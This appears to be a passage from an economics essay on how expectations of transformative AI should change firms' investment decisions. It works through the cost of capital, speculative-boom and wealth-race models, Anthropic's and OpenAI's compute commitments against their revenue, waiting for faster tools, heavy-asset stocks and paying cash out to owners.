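The ordinary firm should invest less in every case, even though its customers, costs and competitors are the same as before. Investment in long-lived assets should fall most because interest is a larger share of what those assets have to earn. An AI firm that puts the chance of a boom at 50 percent should invest much more. One that puts it at 4 percent should cut back if it has to pay the full 3.5-point increase in the cost of capital. The chance has to reach about 11 percent before the boost from a possible boom offsets that increase.

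Which column applies depends on how the firm's profits move with the AI boom. Investors want the extra three points on shares that pay off mainly in a boom, when investors will already be rich. A grocery chain whose profits had nothing to do with AI would face something closer to the half point. If the chain would lose some customers in a boom, investors might even accept a lower return, because its shares would do best when other shares did badly, but its expected earnings would also be lower. Most firms probably fall between the two columns. If many of them build less, shortages will push up their prices, and the cuts in investment will be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

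A finance director who looked only at bond yields could therefore misjudge the cost of capital. In Maresca's model the safe rate is near zero, but the equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20. A firm that raised money by selling shares as risky as the overall market would need to earn over 20 percent, and at that rate the $100 building is worth about $57. The same firm could borrow very cheaply if it had safe income to pledge, as the owner of a warehouse on a long lease might.

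### Money raised in a boom

These calculations assume that investors price capital correctly. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, investors temporarily overvalue capital and finance more of it than rational investors would, and the extra capital can remain useful after prices fall.

In his model, AI capital does work that people used to do, so more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. Owners save a larger share as they get richer, and so accept a lower return. In the long run their required return is ρ/(1 + θ*W*), where *W* is their total wealth and θ measures how strongly they want to accumulate it. If ρ is 5 percent and θ*W* rises from 0.25 to 1, the required return falls from 4 to 2.5 percent. The economy can therefore settle in either of two lasting situations, one where capital is scarce and owners demand a high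 return, and another where capital is plentiful and owners are wealthy enough to accept a low one.

Rational investors who start in the first situation stay there. Below a certain amount of capital, AI capital earns less than the return that owners still require, and investors don't value it today at the low interest rates of an economy that hasn't been built. A mistaken belief can make up for this shortfall. If investors think capital earns a few percentage points more than it does, its price rises and firms build faster. Interest rates also rise during this period because firms are competing for money.

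In the model, investors then gradually learn the truth, and the extra return they imagine falls as *x*₀/(1 + *h*₀*t*), where *x*₀ is its starting size and *h*₀ is the speed at which they first learn. If they begin by imagining 6 extra percentage points and *h*₀ is 0.5 a year, they still imagine 3 points after two years and 1.5 points after six. As capital accumulates, the imagined return needed to sustain the boom also shrinks. If firms install enough capital before the imagined return falls below the level needed, share prices fall back but the economy keeps the capital, along with higher wages and lower interest rates. If investors learn too quickly, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it started.

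The model is an illustration, and Caballero doesn't estimate how close the present boom is to the threshold. How long the capital lasts probably matters a lot. At the depreciation rates used in the earlier examples, three years after firms stopped building, their buildings would retain about 91 percent of their capacity, but their chips only 42 percent. A boom that spends mostly on chips therefore has less time to succeed than one that builds railways.

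Caballero reads Andrews and Farboodi's result as support for his model, since news of faster AI progress makes a future of plentiful capital and low rates more likely. This fits the fall in long-term yields but fits short-term yields less well. His model has rates rising during the boom, while real yields fell most at the shortest maturities around the releases that brought AI forecasts forward.

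In this account workers gain from the boom, and the investors who finance it bear the losses when prices correct. A manager should therefore be careful about treating a high share price as a reason to build. If investors pay $100 for new shares worth $80, and the firm spends the $100 on a data center worth $90, the firm becomes $90 more valuable and the new shareholders' stake is worth $80. The old shareholders gain $10 even though the project loses $10, but they would gain $20 if the firm sold the shares and kept the cash. The high price is a reason to sell shares, though a manager who knows they are overpriced may be breaking the law by selling them without saying so. It is a reason to build only if investors require the firm to spend the money on data centers.

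## Building before the transition, and the cost of a wrong date

A firm that has raised money still has to decide when to spend it. It has reason to build early because data centers take a year or two to build, and its share of the economy after the transition may depend on what it owns when the transition comes. New capacity may also pay for itself before the transition, in which case its owner need not worry much about what happens afterwards. But a firm that orders capacity for a particular date owes the money whether or not revenue has arrived by then, and it can run out of cash if the date is wrong by a year.

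### Earning the money back beforehand

If λ is 30 percent and the chips have no value after the transition, the $100 batch has to earn $65 a year. A firm with customers waiting for capacity may well earn that much. A batch that earns $80 a year is worth 80/0.65, or $123, even if its owner is sure that the transition will make it worthless.

Anthropic's figures look far better than that if one counts only the computing that served its customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on that computing, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar. That average may not apply to the next chip, which might not serve customers at all. Serving them used at most 27 percent of the computing budget, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent.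 Anthropic says that customers want more than it can supply, yet it gave most of its compute to research, so it presumably expects the next chip to pay off mainly through better models later. Across all its computing, revenue was $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter, up from $0.40 in early 2025.

Profits earned before the transition are a reason to build even if timelines are short. Short timelines strengthen that reason only if earnings grow as the transition approaches, for instance because each better model brings in more customers. Otherwise, an earlier transition leaves fewer years to earn those profits.

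Building times are different, because they make delay itself expensive. Wachter and Wachter's firms need only a year's notice of a boom. Suppose instead that chips and the data center around them take two years to deliver, and the firm pays $100 on delivery. If the chips are running when the transition comes, they are worth $300. If they arrive later, they are worth only their price, because everyone else has built by then. With the same $35 of yearly earnings, 25 percent depreciation and 10 percent required return as before, the gain from placing the order, in today's dollars, is:

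| Average wait for the transition | Order today | Order in a year | Lost by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years (λ = 5%) | $19 | $16 | 14% |
| 3 years 4 months (λ = 30%) | $41 | $28 | 33% |
| 1 year | $16 | $5 | 67% |

A year's delay costs more the nearer the transition is. But as the average wait gets shorter, the gain from ordering today rises and then falls. With these numbers, it is largest when the average wait is about three and a half years. If the wait is much shorter, the transition will probably come before the chips arrive, and a firm that believes this should rent or buy existing capacity instead of building more.

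### A race that leaves every share the same

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which transformative AI replaces all human labor at once, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labor depends on its wealth at that moment, relative to the average, raised to a power *s*. If *s* is 0, every household gets the same share. If *s* is 1, a household with 10 percent more wealth gets 10 percent more AI labor, and if *s* is 2, it gets about 21 percent more. The total amount of AI labor is fixed, so when one household gets more, others get less.

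An extra dollar saved therefore earns its ordinary return and also raises the household's share of AI labor if a transition comes. Suppose every household has $100,000 of capital, *s* is 1, the AI labor each would receive is worth $700,000 today, and the chance of a transition next year is 1 percent. A household that saves $1,000 more will be 1 percent richer than the others, which gives it a 1 percent chance of receiving $7,000 in extra AI labor. That chance is worth $70, or 7 percent of the extra saving. If capital otherwise earns 3 percent, the household's expected return is 10 percent. Bonds carry no claim on AI labor in the model, so nobody will lend for less than 10 percent.

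Maresca sets the chances of a transition from two forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years. He assumes that productivity grows 30 percent a year after the transition. Interest rates in the first year are then:

| How AI labor depends on wealth | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
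|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*s* = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| In proportion (*s* = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Much more than in proportion (*s* = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the effect comes from the existence of a contest, and making the contest fiercer adds little. Without the contest, households run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich later, whereas with it they save about 80 percent of total output.

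Because every household starts with the same wealth and beliefs, they all save the same amount and nobody's share changes. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all saved less, but any household that did so alone would lose.

He calls the savings rates extreme and expects borrowing limits and differences in belief to moderate them. His forecasts also come from people who follow AI closely, and most savers don't. The ten-year real yield was about 1.9 percent in April 2026, far below the model's interest rates, so either savers don't expect a transition soon or they don't think extra savings would get them a larger share of the gains.

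### From households to firms

The model's only firm doesn't plan ahead. Each year it rents whatever capital households have saved, and the more they save, the less the last dollar of capital earns. Investment rises sharply in the model only because savers accept a low return to get the claim that comes with owning capital.

In the model, a dollar of capital brings the same claim whether it paid for a warehouse or a data center. Real savers would probably distinguish between the two. If they thought that only shares in AI companies would give them a part of the later economy, those companies could raise money cheaply, while a grocery chain would have to compete with the high rate on bonds. Adding 7 points to the required return cuts the value of the chain's $100 building to 13/0.20, or $65. The same race could push an AI developer to build more and an ordinary firm to build less.

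A similar contest could take place between the developers themselves. Suppose three developers will divide a prize of $1,000 billion at the transition, in proportion to the compute each owns that day, and, for simplicity, that the compute earns nothing until then. With λ at 5 percent, the expected prize is $50 billion for each year that they hold compute, and each developer does best to spend about $11 billion a year on holding it. With λ at 30 percent, the expected prize is $300 billion a year and each spends about $67 billion. Shorter timelines therefore raise spending sixfold, but each developer still gets a third of the prize.

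If all three halved their spending, each would keep its third of the prize and save $33 billion a year. But a developer that halved its spending alone would see its share fall to a fifth and end up worse off. If extra compute brings a more than proportional advantage, the developers can together spend as much as the whole prize is worth. With *s* at 1.5, each spends $100 billion a year for an expected prize of $100 billion.

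The example's result depends heavily on the prize being fixed. More compute also does more useful work, so some of the developers' spending would create value instead of only moving it between them, and real spending would be less wasteful than in the example. On the other hand, a household that saves too little in Maresca's model ends up with a smaller share of AI labor, while a developer that falls far enough behind may have no business. Neither the example nor Maresca's model includes a developer that can't pay its bills while it waits for the prize, the possibility that worries the head of Anthropic most.

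### Why Anthropic did not buy a trillion dollars of compute

In his February 2026 interview, Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more compute. Amodei had said he was about 90 percent sure that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, roughly fifty-fifty, that it would come within one to three. Patel thought someone who believed this should want the biggest data center available, since the work such AI could do would be worth trillions.

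Amodei answered that he is less sure about when the revenue will come than about the technology. He said trillions in revenue might follow one or two years after the AI exists, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Even if an AI could invent a cure for every disease, for example, he said people would still have to make the drugs, test them and get them approved, and even the Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

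A developer has to order compute a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If managers assumed that this would continue, they would order $1 trillion a year of compute to start at the end of 2027. Such contracts run for about five years, so they would be committing to spend $5 trillion. The table shows the results for his two growth rates and for a case in which tenfold growth resumes a year late. The bottom row assumes that growth then continues at the same rate until revenue covers the bill.

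| | Revenue grows 10 times a year | Revenue grows 5 times a year | 10 times a year, but a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue, start of 2026 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| End of 2026 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| End of 2027 | $1,000 billion | $250 billion | $100 billion |
| Compute bill per year from then on | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
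| Gap at the end of 2027 | none | $750 billion a year | $900 billion a year |
| Cash needed until revenue catches up | none | about $395 billion | about $610 billion |

Fivefold growth would be extraordinary for an ordinary company, but here it would ruin the firm. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would leave "no hedge on earth" against bankruptcy. Even a correct forecast is not especially profitable, because revenue in the first column only just covers the compute, leaving nothing for salaries.

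In the bottom row, a shortage of cash ruins the firm. With fivefold growth, revenue would catch up with the bill in under 11 months. A firm that could borrow $395 billion until then would survive and become very large. But it would be asking lenders for nearly five times what Anthropic raised in its record share sale, just after its own forecast had failed.

Anthropic aimed for enough compute to support hundreds of billions in revenue, and accepted that it would miss some sales if growth stayed at tenfold. Amodei said things would have to go pretty badly for the company to be in trouble. He thought some competitors had not done the arithmetic.

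For the owners, whether this caution makes sense depends on the bold plan's chance of success and how much success would bring. Suppose the cautious plan makes the company worth $1 trillion either way, while the bold plan makes it worth $3 trillion if the date is right and nothing if it is wrong. The bold plan then needs a better than one-in-three chance of success. If the technology has an even chance of arriving in time, and revenue then has an even chance of following quickly, the bold plan has only a one-in-four chance, so the cautious plan is better even though a transition within a few years is quite likely. If the bold plan would instead make the company worth $5 trillion, a one-in-four chance is enough to justify it.

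### Profit as a forecasting error

In Amodei's stylized example, a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion of revenue and leaves a $50 billion profit, and the other half to train new models. If customers want only $75 billion of service, serving them takes a quarter of the compute, training gets the other three-quarters, and the developer loses $25 billion. If they want $225 billion, training gets only a quarter and the profit rises to $125 billion.

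On this account, a developer makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. Patel asked whether Anthropic's plan to be profitable by 2028 therefore meant it was systematically buying too little. Amodei denied this and said demand was hard to predict.

The example also weakens the bankruptcy argument a little. A developer that bought too much compute can at least use it to train a better model, while a landlord has no such use for empty offices. Amodei thinks this use has diminishing returns, because a model's ability grows only with the logarithm of the compute used to train it. Raising training's share of compute from 50 to 70 percent would allow a training run only 1.4 times as large.

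### Would the AI create its own demand?

Patel first replied that real geniuses wouldn't need to wait for customers. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies, or a developer could put them to work on AI research. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses.

This is a good argument for compute that a firm can buy after the geniuses exist. Investors who had seen AI do Nobel-level research might well lend a few hundred billion dollars against what it would do next. The argument is much weaker for an order the firm has to sign a year or two earlier, when it can show investors only a forecast. New companies and new research also take time to bring in money, while suppliers expect to be paid every month. The planner in *GATE* doesn't face this problem when it invests $25 trillion in AI in a single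 year, because it can't go bankrupt.

When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would bring much more than spending $300 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei granted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Who is right depends on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can catch up within months, as open models have tended to do, a cautious developer can let others overspend and perhaps buy their data centers cheaply afterwards. But if a leader's AI speeds up its own research so much that nobody can catch up, the money saved won't help the cautious developer.

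Amodei also estimated that the industry as a whole was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would make about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year, about what his beliefs imply. Patel noted that these figures were for the industry, not Anthropic. He said the company's caution made sense to him but would suit someone who thought trillions in AI revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected that, saying he found it hard to see how the revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030.

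### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Events since February give a partial test. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) puts second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

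| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue at that pace for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | | $19 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 147% | $46 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion | 45% | $67 billion |

By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue pace had passed the $50 billion that fivefold growth would have produced by year-end. Another quarter of 45 percent growth would bring it to about $97 billion, close to tenfold growth. So far, revenue has roughly followed the optimistic curve that Amodei refused to bet on.

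But growth of 45 percent a quarter is only about 4.4-fold a year, less than the rate he said would bankrupt a firm that had planned for tenfold growth. The best guess about next year's revenue changed greatly within three months. A manager who had ordered compute for 2027 based on the second quarter would have regretted it by October.

His account of profit has held up fairly well too. Anthropic credits the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the capacity it used in the second quarter had been ordered in 2025, when it expected much less demand. Demand exceeded those expectations, and the company reported an operating profit. It now warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

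### What Anthropic now owes

Anthropic has since committed to far more. Published totals differ a good deal because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that Reuters took its September figure from a confidential draft, that Anthropic blacked out the total in the October filing, and that MarketWatch's estimate includes spending that Anthropic may never make. The largest figure comes from an amended November filing, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

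| Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| September 29 | at least $518 billion | Spending over a decade, about 80% of it due whatever happens |
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion reserved for 2028–2031 |
| October 26 | up to $807 billion | Commitments and possible spending added together |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations up to 2045, mostly for computing |

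Differences in counting don't explain all of the increase. In the October prospectus, by thezvi's account, Anthropic promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. A week later, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, an amendment put the minimum at $276.2 billion. Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so if a data center is late, the payments for it are too. Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts if the supplier breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach, but not because its own sales are slow.

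Anthropic is also adding a new kind of fixed cost. It plans its own data centers, where partners supply the land and power and Anthropic leases the computing equipment, paying $125.2 billion over five years.

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. That average is about a tenth of the $1 trillion a year in Amodei's example, but 1.5 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest pace.

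Anthropic has room to be wrong for roughly four and a half years if its revenue stops growing and stays at $67 billion a year, not counting salaries. Marketing and the cloud companies' fees take about a fifth of revenue, which leaves some $54 billion a year to set against a bill of $106 billion. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It raised another $107 billion in November, including $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If revenue fell by half, the money would last about three years, again before salaries.

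So Anthropic could survive a transition that came several years late, provided its customers stayed. This agrees with what Amodei said in February, though the financial cushion comes largely from investors who bought shares while they were optimistic.

### Automating the research

Anthropic's prospectus gives a reason for taking even this much risk. thezvi reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would do the research that produces better AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. If that is true, what a developer owns in the next few years matters more than in the three-firm example, because whoever closes the loop first will move further ahead of the rest. It would also explain why Anthropic uses two-thirds of its compute for research while customers wait. But a company selling shares has an incentive to present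 its largest expense as essential, so the claim is weaker evidence than the spending itself.

Anthropic lists the same plan among its risks. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns that self-improving models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might come too fast for the company to test them and add safeguards.

In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own, but in thezvi's reading it won't slow down unless its rivals do too. The three developers in the race would all gain by cutting back together, but any one that did so alone would lose. A year or two is also about the length of the timing error that Amodei said would destroy a firm that had bought too much. Anthropic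 could probably afford a pause because sales of its existing models would continue, but the larger a developer's fixed bills, the more an agreement to slow down would cost it.

### OpenAI's bill and its slower autumn

OpenAI has committed to spend more on compute than Anthropic, with less revenue. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised the compute spending it projected to investors by more than 40 percent between February and July. For signed contracts, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic at face value, including optional amounts. It lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, but OpenAI hasn't published most of its terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of its committed spending is fixed.

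OpenAI was still adding capacity in November. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reports an agreement for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, worth some $27–41 billion at Amodei's rough cost per gigawatt.

OpenAI's revenue, however, had stopped growing. In late September investors had heard that the company was taking in $70 billion a year, but the true figure was about $50 billion, and the difference was attributed to partners' revenue. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the pace was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target for the quarter. The *Journal*'s sources blamed a cool reception for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model.

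OpenAI's signed contracts total more than 14 times its yearly revenue at the current pace, compared with about 10 times for Anthropic, measured the same way. The Oracle contract, worth about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027, would cost about $60 billion a year. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 and still expects to burn $40 billion of cash that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If revenue stayed at $50 billion and spending didn't change, it would burn about $95 billion in 2027.

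OpenAI mostly lost ground to a competitor, so none of this shows that the transition is further away. Of what businesses spent on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the OpenRouter marketplace, OpenAI's share rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s. A developer can forecast the industry's revenue correctly and still misjudge its own, and a contract of five or more years outlasts many such swings.

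The companies that build the data centers share this risk. On December 4, the day after the report, shares in Oracle fell 9.4 percent, in the data-center company CoreWeave 12.2 percent and in the chip maker Cerebras 17.7 percent, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026). OpenAI may account for up to 45 percent of Oracle's contracted work. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI, and its total debt is about $167 billion including leases.

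Some suppliers have also invested in their customers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD were among the investors in Anthropic's $26 billion private sale. If the revenue came late, they would lose money on their shares while Anthropic struggled to pay for chips and capacity.

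## Waiting, other assets and other uses of the money

A developer has to order compute before the revenue arrives, but most firms can act on short timelines without signing a long contract. They can put off a project until AI can do the work faster, buy assets that AI can't easily copy, return money to their owners, or pay to make the transition safer.

### When it pays to wait for faster tools

Suppose a firm wants to rewrite its billing software, which would take its programmers five years with today's tools. If better AI doubles their speed every year, a team that waits a year can do the job in two and a half years. It finishes three and a half years from now, a year and a half before a team that starts today and keeps using today's tools.

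More generally, let a job take *T* years now, and let the time it needs shrink at a continuous rate *g*. A firm that waits *s* years finishes after

*s* + *T* × e^(−*gs*)

years. Waiting one more day adds a day to the delay and takes *gT*e^(−*gs*) days off the work. The firm should wait until that saving has fallen to exactly one day, which gives

**best delay = ln(*gT*) / *g***

if *gT* is greater than 1, and no delay otherwise. The work then takes 1/*g* years. When speed doubles every year, *g* is ln 2, or 0.69. The firm should wait about 1.8 years, do the five-year job in 1.4 years and finish after 3.2. It should start any job shorter than 1.4 years immediately.

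Faster progress can shorten the best delay, because the tools become good enough sooner. If speed doubles every four months, the firm should wait only 1.1 years and will finish 1.6 years from now.

The idea of waiting for faster computers began half as a joke, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999). The paper assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a scientist should immediately start any calculation that would take less than 26 months on a current computer. If it would take 41 months, the scientist would finish three months earlier by waiting a year and then buying a newer computer.

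Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to starships, whose crews may never leave if they expect a faster ship to overtake them. He found that there is one best departure date even if ships keep getting faster. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimated that the top speed of vehicles has doubled about every 15 years since the first steam locomotives. At that rate, waiting for a faster ship would not get a crew to a star sooner if today's ships could reach it in less than about 22 years.

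Kennedy thought a sudden leap that would justify waiting was unlikely. People with short AI timelines expect something close to one. If the arrival rate is 30 percent a year, a five-year project has only a 22 percent chance of finishing before the transition, while a three-month project has a 93 percent chance. A firm that expects this rate should prefer projects that pay off within months, even before it accounts for gradual progress.

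### When the waiting rule fails

A programming team can switch to a better model halfway through a project. If the billing team starts now and adopts each improvement as it comes, it finishes in 2.2 years, a year before the team that waits. The waiting team works for only 1.4 years, though, so its wages cost a third less.

A firm that waits for a system to become cheaper to build may lose more than it saves. Suppose a system costs $1 million to build today, the cost halves each year, and the required return is 10 percent. If the system would save the firm $800,000 a year, waiting a year cuts the cost by $545,000 in today's dollars but loses savings worth $727,000, so the firm should build now. If it would save $400,000 a year, the firm should wait one year but not two. Waiting is more expensive still if a rival starts now and permanently takes customers.

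Waiting can also prevent the firm from learning how to do the job. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School describes spending years building teaching games and the software to make them. A few prompts to GPT-4 later replaced much of that work. He writes that his teams could have waited, but also that they could never have built the AI versions without first learning to make the games themselves.

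Finally, progress can stop. *Simulations* (2012), which restates the rule for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If tools stopped improving on the day the billing team began its 1.8-year wait, the team would finish after 6.8 years, instead of the five it would have needed if it had started immediately.

### Installing now, running a pilot or waiting

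Many ordinary firms face this choice when they buy AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models it over two periods. The firm can install a full system now, run a small pilot, or do nothing until the next generation of AI arrives. A system earns more when the AI is better and when the firm is more skilled at using it. A system installed now gains only part of the next generation's improvement, because the firm has built it around today's models. A pilot earns nothing, but it makes the firm more skilled, and the firm can still decline to install anything later.

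Suppose the full system costs $2 million and earns $800,000 in the first period, while a pilot costs $120,000 and raises the firm's skill by half. With Tewari's other settings, the options are worth the following amounts, in thousands of dollars:

| Expected quality of the next AI (today's = 1) | Install now, gaining 20% of the improvement | Install now, gaining 70% | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
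| 1.4 | −174 | 16 | −103 | 0 |
| 1.8 | −98 | 282 | 117 | 14 |
| 2.4 | 16 | 681 | 726 | 160 |

A firm whose system gains 70 percent of the improvement in AI should install that system now if the firm expects modest progress, but should run a pilot if it expects AI to become 2.4 times as good. Faster progress makes every option more valuable, and it helps the pilot most because the skills a firm builds in a pilot let it use all of the improvement. A firm that expects rapid progress may therefore have good reason to delay its largest purchase and spend more on trials.

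If the average quality of the next AI stays the same, greater uncertainty about it also makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can skip a disappointing generation. The value of installing now doesn't change.

The dollar values come from illustrative settings, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specializes in AI and business software. The model also assumes that being able to upgrade easily costs nothing, although a system that can switch AI models often costs more to build. There is some evidence that firms do wait. *Awaiting the prompt?*, a 2026 working paper that Tewari cites, reports that companies whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. The paper attributes this to the value of waiting under uncertainty.

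### Assets that AI can't quickly copy

If AI can soon write any program, a company whose main asset is its software will face many more competitors. A pipeline owner has less to fear, because a competitor with a perfect AI-made design would still need steel, land and permits. In February 2026 Josh Brown, the head of Ritholtz Wealth Management, called such businesses HALO, for heavy assets and low obsolescence. The Daily Upside's *Wall Street HALO Beckons Investors Trying to Ward Off AI-Driven Losses* quotes him calling them "immune to Claude Code", Anthropic's programming tool.

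By then the shares had already risen a long way. *The HALO effect* (2026), a Goldman Sachs report from the same month, lists power grids, pipelines, transport networks and critical machinery as typical assets. The bank's basket of capital-intensive companies had outperformed its basket of companies with few physical assets by 35 percent since 2025. The two baskets also traded at almost the same valuations, so a buyer in February no longer got the heavy assets at a discount.

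The gap was wider in emerging markets. Capital-intensive shares would have returned 115 percent since late 2025, compared with 7 percent for the others, according to Goldman Sachs' *HALO Stocks in Emerging Markets Could Extend Rally as Heavy Industries Surge* (2026). But the bank credits the AI boom's demand for infrastructure, so some of these shares probably rose because investors expected AI spending to continue, and would be poor protection if it stopped. Ehsan (2026), in *The Anti-AI ETF Is Here*, raises the same doubt about a fund that holds makers of engines and air conditioners as a refuge from software, because its largest holding may already be profiting from AI.

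War and inflation also affected these prices. Morningstar's *Could European Stocks Be the Home of the Anti-AI Trade?* reports that European energy shares are up 41 percent for the year, utilities 13 percent and mining companies 4 percent, while technology shares are down about 2 percent. The Iran war had raised oil prices, which helps oil producers and hurts many other owners of heavy assets. The rise in energy shares is therefore a poor guide to what investors think about AI.

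Heavy assets can still lose value. Business Today's *RIL, Bharti Airtel, ONGC, Tata Motors PV among top 'HALO' picks* reports a warning from the Indian broker Geojit that asset-heavy companies need constant heavy spending, tend to be expensive and can become obsolete. Self-driving trucks, for example, could make existing truck fleets obsolete. Ben Needham, a fund manager at Ninety One, thinks the market "got a bit infatuated" with these companies and would buy businesses that need little capital "all day long", according to Sanders (2026), in *Ninety One's Needham*.

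Higher interest rates are a further danger because they reduce the value of long-lived assets most. Yet Goldman Sachs' *The HALO Effect* gives higher real yields as one reason that investors moved into tangible assets. Both can be true, because higher rates also hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, and some owners of heavy assets, such as regulated utilities, may be able to pass higher costs on to customers.

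The permits and building times that protect an existing pipeline also make it hard for a manager to build another, so most of the gain goes to people who already own pipelines. A buyer of shares doesn't have this problem. Land is the extreme case, because buying a site adds no land. The buyer gains if the transition makes space scarcer, but if many firms expect the transition, they bid up the price until the advantage is gone. Expecting transformative AI helps a firm most where it can still get something scarce at an ordinary price, such as a grid connection for a future data center.

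### Returning cash to the owners

A firm that expects its assets to be worthless after the transition can stop replacing them and pay out the money instead. The $100 building from the earlier examples earns $13 a year. If the firm spends $3 on keeping it in good condition, the owners receive $10 every year until the transition. If it spends nothing, they receive $13 at first, and the payments shrink by 3 percent a year. The $100 batch of chips earns $35, of which $25 goes on replacements. With λ at 30 percent and a 10 percent required return, the owners' payments are worth:

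| Asset | Firm keeps replacing what wears out | Firm pays everything out |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $25 | $30 |
| Chips | $25 | $54 |

For the chips, paying everything out more than doubles the value to the owners. If the chips' value after the transition, *W*, were above 1, the firm should replace them instead.

A firm might also keep some cash in case the transition creates bargains. Suppose it holds $100 million that it could use in the transition to buy assets worth $150 million from distressed competitors. The expected gain is $15 million a year if λ is 30 percent and $2.5 million if λ is 5 percent. If the cash earns 4 percent and the firm pays 21 percent tax on the interest, holding it costs the owners only $840,000 a year in tax.

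The case for a reserve assumes that the firm couldn't raise the money when a bargain appeared, which is more plausible for a family business than for Alphabet. It also assumes that the cash would still buy things after the transition and that the managers wouldn't waste it first. A listed company whose shareholders doubt any of this should pay the money out to them.

*Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the bonds of American companies before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Companies whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI had to pay about 0.08 percentage points more to borrow for each standard deviation of exposure, even though their shares rose over the same period.

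Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes $80 million, so its shares are worth $20 million. AI then makes the company equally likely to be worth $60 million or $160 million. Its average value rises to $110 million, but lenders now expect to get back only $70 million, because they receive $60 million in the bad case and only the $80 million they are owed in the good one. The shares are worth $40 million on average.

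Gandhi and colleagues argue that lenders also worry that successful companies will pass the gains from AI to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. Borrowing costs rose less at companies with stronger oversight, which fits this explanation, and more at companies closer to default. When the researchers assigned AI exposure to companies at random 1,000 times, no trial produced as large an effect.

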